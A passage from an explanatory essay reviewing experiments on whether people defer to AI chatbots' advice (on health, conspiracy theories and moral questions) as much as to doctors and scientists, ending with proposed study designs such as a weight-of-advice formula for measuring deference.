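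The second experiment, with 1,230 people in the UK, added a question about following the advice and a small test of behaviour. People said they were less willing, by at least 0.3 standard deviations, to follow advice that involved AI. But when the researchers offered a link to the service that had supposedly given the answers, 18.5 per cent of the AI group saved it, compared with 19.3 per cent of the doctor group. Saving a link takes one click, and people may do it out of curiosity, so this shows interest in the chatbot rather than willingness to follow its advice.

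Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, studied how people respond when the advice is poor. They took patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer the same questions. Four physicians sorted the AI's answers by accuracy. In one of three experiments, 96 people imagined they were the patient and rated a mixture of the answers without knowing who had written them. The table shows their average ratings on a five-point scale.

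| Source of the answer | Trustworthiness | Tendency to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The differences in the last column could be due to chance, so people seemed about as ready to follow poor AI advice as to follow a doctor's. Some of the answers in the bottom row may have been better than their label, which would make this result less alarming. The physicians who sorted the answers knew they were judging an AI, and six other physicians who judged the AI's and doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy.

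### What later experiments found

In newer studies, people talk with a chatbot instead of reading a single answer. For *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues recruited 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or some other claim that experts reject. Each had a short conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief using facts and evidence. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to an "expert".

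Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other claims fell by about 5. The speaker's supposed identity made no detectable difference. The researchers never said that the expert was human, and only 45 per cent of the expert group clearly described the expert as a person, while 21 per cent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

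*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and got a different result. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. The supposed person was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, not a medical expert. Participants also saw the person as more neutral than the AI, the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts.

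Ballot and colleagues may have overestimated the effect of the human label, because they excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. Suspicious people may be harder to persuade, although these 87 had started out with beliefs similar to the other participants'. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when the subject is their health, or that opinions of chatbots have worsened since the earlier experiment. People's opinion of a particular AI can also affect how much it persuades them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for views that most economists share, and it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

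The effect of the source can still be small. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 Americans read health advice from a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, then rated on a four-point scale whether a fictional patient should take it. For two questions, about diet and chest pain, the average rating was 3.36 for the nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. Whether the advice matched common expectations mattered more. Expected advice averaged 3.40 and surprising advice 3.12, though both were accurate.

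Some of the clearest evidence of a gap between stated trust and actual deference comes from research on moral advice. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements roughly equally after hearing from either. Stated trust also didn't match advice-taking in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment on country populations.

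In the 2026 experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Tsuchiya and Baba, many people also adopted wrong answers from AI even when they had started with the right one. A general suspicion of AI would protect people only if it made them resist such answers, and these results suggest that many don't.

### Why people follow advice they say they distrust

Convenience explains much of the gap between what people say in surveys and what they do. Suppose the man expects his doctor to be right 95 times in 100, a chatbot 80 times and his own guess 60 times. He would tell a pollster that he trusts the chatbot less than a doctor, but if his next appointment is three weeks away, he would still do better to follow the chatbot than to guess. His answer and his behavior are consistent, because the pollster asked him to compare the chatbot with a doctor, while he was choosing between the chatbot and no advice.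 But convenience can't explain the die-rolling experiment or the saved links, where the human source was just as easy to use.

People also think of different technologies when they hear "AI". When Gottfried and colleagues asked what technology first came to mind, about three in ten people mentioned chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. Adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society, even though they use it more. A student can worry about what AI will do to jobs and still believe its explanation of a chemistry problem.

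People may also trust particular systems more than AI in general. Sobolev and Sleboda told 713 people about a tool that detects early signs of cervical cancer, and trust in it averaged 3.18 on a five-point scale, slightly above the middle. That score can't be compared directly with the 15.1 per cent, because the question about the tool didn't mention a human expert. Vague wording can't fully explain the stated distrust, however. AP-NORC asked specifically about information from chatbots and search results, and half of the public still lacked confidence in it.

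Fluent, tailored answers could win people over despite their doubts. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, people rated even the less accurate AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' (averages of 4.48 and 3.97). *Me vs. the machine?* reports that people said they were averse to AI advice but rated it better and more effective than human advice when they read it. The advantage shrank when they knew ChatGPT had written it. Fluency is probably a large part of AI's appeal in ordinary use, where the alternative may be a hurried doctor or a confusing website. But it does not explain why an AI label made so little difference in the studies by Böhm and Boissin, because the wording was equally fluent under either label.

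The best explanation for those results is that people judged the content more than the source. Böhm's participants thought less of the author but not of the text. Boissin and colleagues also conclude that the facts and evidence persuaded people.

If this is right, much of what these experiments measured was persuasion rather than deference. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after reading good evidence against it has at least partly judged the matter for himself. He could still distrust AI without inconsistency, just as a juror can accept an argument from a lawyer he dislikes.

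People can judge advice by its content only if they have the ability to do so. Participants in Landrum's experiment tended to rate accurate advice lower because it surprised them. The man has heard that aspirin protects the heart, so advice not to take it may seem wrong to him whether it comes from a chatbot or a scientist. He might also believe a chatbot that wrongly told him to take it, because it confirmed what he already thought.

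### Whether trust in scientists shows the same gap

People don't always act on their trust in human experts either. Landrum and colleagues cite research in which trust in medical professionals predicts whether patients follow treatment and take preventive measures. But the World Health Organization estimated in *Adherence to Long-Term Therapies* (2003) that only about half of patients with chronic illnesses in rich countries take their treatment as prescribed, although most people trust doctors. Johanna Birkhäuer and colleagues pooled 47 studies in *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (2017) and found that patients who trusted their clinicians more were more satisfied and said they felt better. Trust was less strongly linked to healthy behaviour, and had no clear link with objective measures of health.

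People, then, often follow doctors' advice less than their stated trust would suggest, but they seem to follow AI's advice more. Part of this contrast comes from what researchers chose to measure. Patients who need a daily pill for years may forget it, run out of money or dislike the side effects, whereas changing an answer on a screen takes no real effort. If researchers measured whether people kept to a chatbot's recommended diet for a year, they would probably find that people followed its advice less than their stated trust suggested, too.

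People also accept the work of scientists they say they distrust. Only a minority of the British public has high trust in company scientists. Yet by mid-2022, more than nine in ten people in the UK aged 12 or over had taken at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, and private companies made all of those vaccines. Many people were probably trusting the health service that offered the vaccine, and some wanted to travel, but a poll about company scientists would have been a poor guide to who would get vaccinated.

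The gap is therefore not unique to AI. A fair comparison has to give both sources the same task, and the experiments that do this have had conflicting results. Reis and colleagues found that people favored the doctor in what they said but not in the links they saved. In Ballot's experiment, a human label strongly affected what people came to believe.

### Questions and tasks that would measure deference

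Existing measures of behaviour capture slightly different things. Everett and colleagues list relying on a system, delegating a decision to it and revising a judgement after its advice, and note that researchers often call the last one persuasion instead of trust. They also doubt that a standard economics game suits AI. In the game, one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back, but an AI probably doesn't value money as a person does.

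A better test of deference would use questions that people can't settle for themselves. Participants would answer, see a bare answer from the source with no argument attached, and then answer again. Researchers can express the change as a fraction:

weight given to advice = (first answer − final answer) / (first answer − advice)

Suppose the man guesses that 10 in 100 people like him would have a serious bleed over ten years on aspirin. A chatbot puts the figure at 3, and he revises his guess to 5. He has given the advice a weight of (10 − 5) / (10 − 3), or about 0.71. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the chatbot, and a weight of 1 would mean he adopted its answer.

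Some people would change their answers even if they didn't respect the source, perhaps because they were unsure of their first answers. Researchers could allow for this by telling another group that a computer had picked the same figure at random. If people gave the figure an average weight of 0.7 when it came from the chatbot and 0.2 when it was random, about 0.5 would be due to what they believed about the chatbot. A third group could be told that the figure came from a scientist, which would allow a direct comparison of deference to scientists and AI that separate surveys can't provide.

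Some of the answers should also be wrong. People who give right and wrong answers the same weight aren't judging the content, or can't, while people who resist the wrong ones are using their own knowledge. Participants should be able to spend a little time or money to check an answer, because someone who does so has not fully deferred.

Surveys could get closer to measuring deference by asking about a specific occasion instead of a general attitude. A pollster might ask people about the last time a chatbot gave them health advice: whether they followed it, whether they checked it first, and what they would have done without it. People forget, though, and some may be embarrassed to admit that they took medical advice from a chatbot. A study could instead recruit people as they ask for advice and contact them a month later, when someone advised to take aspirin, for example, would at least know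 whether he had bought any.
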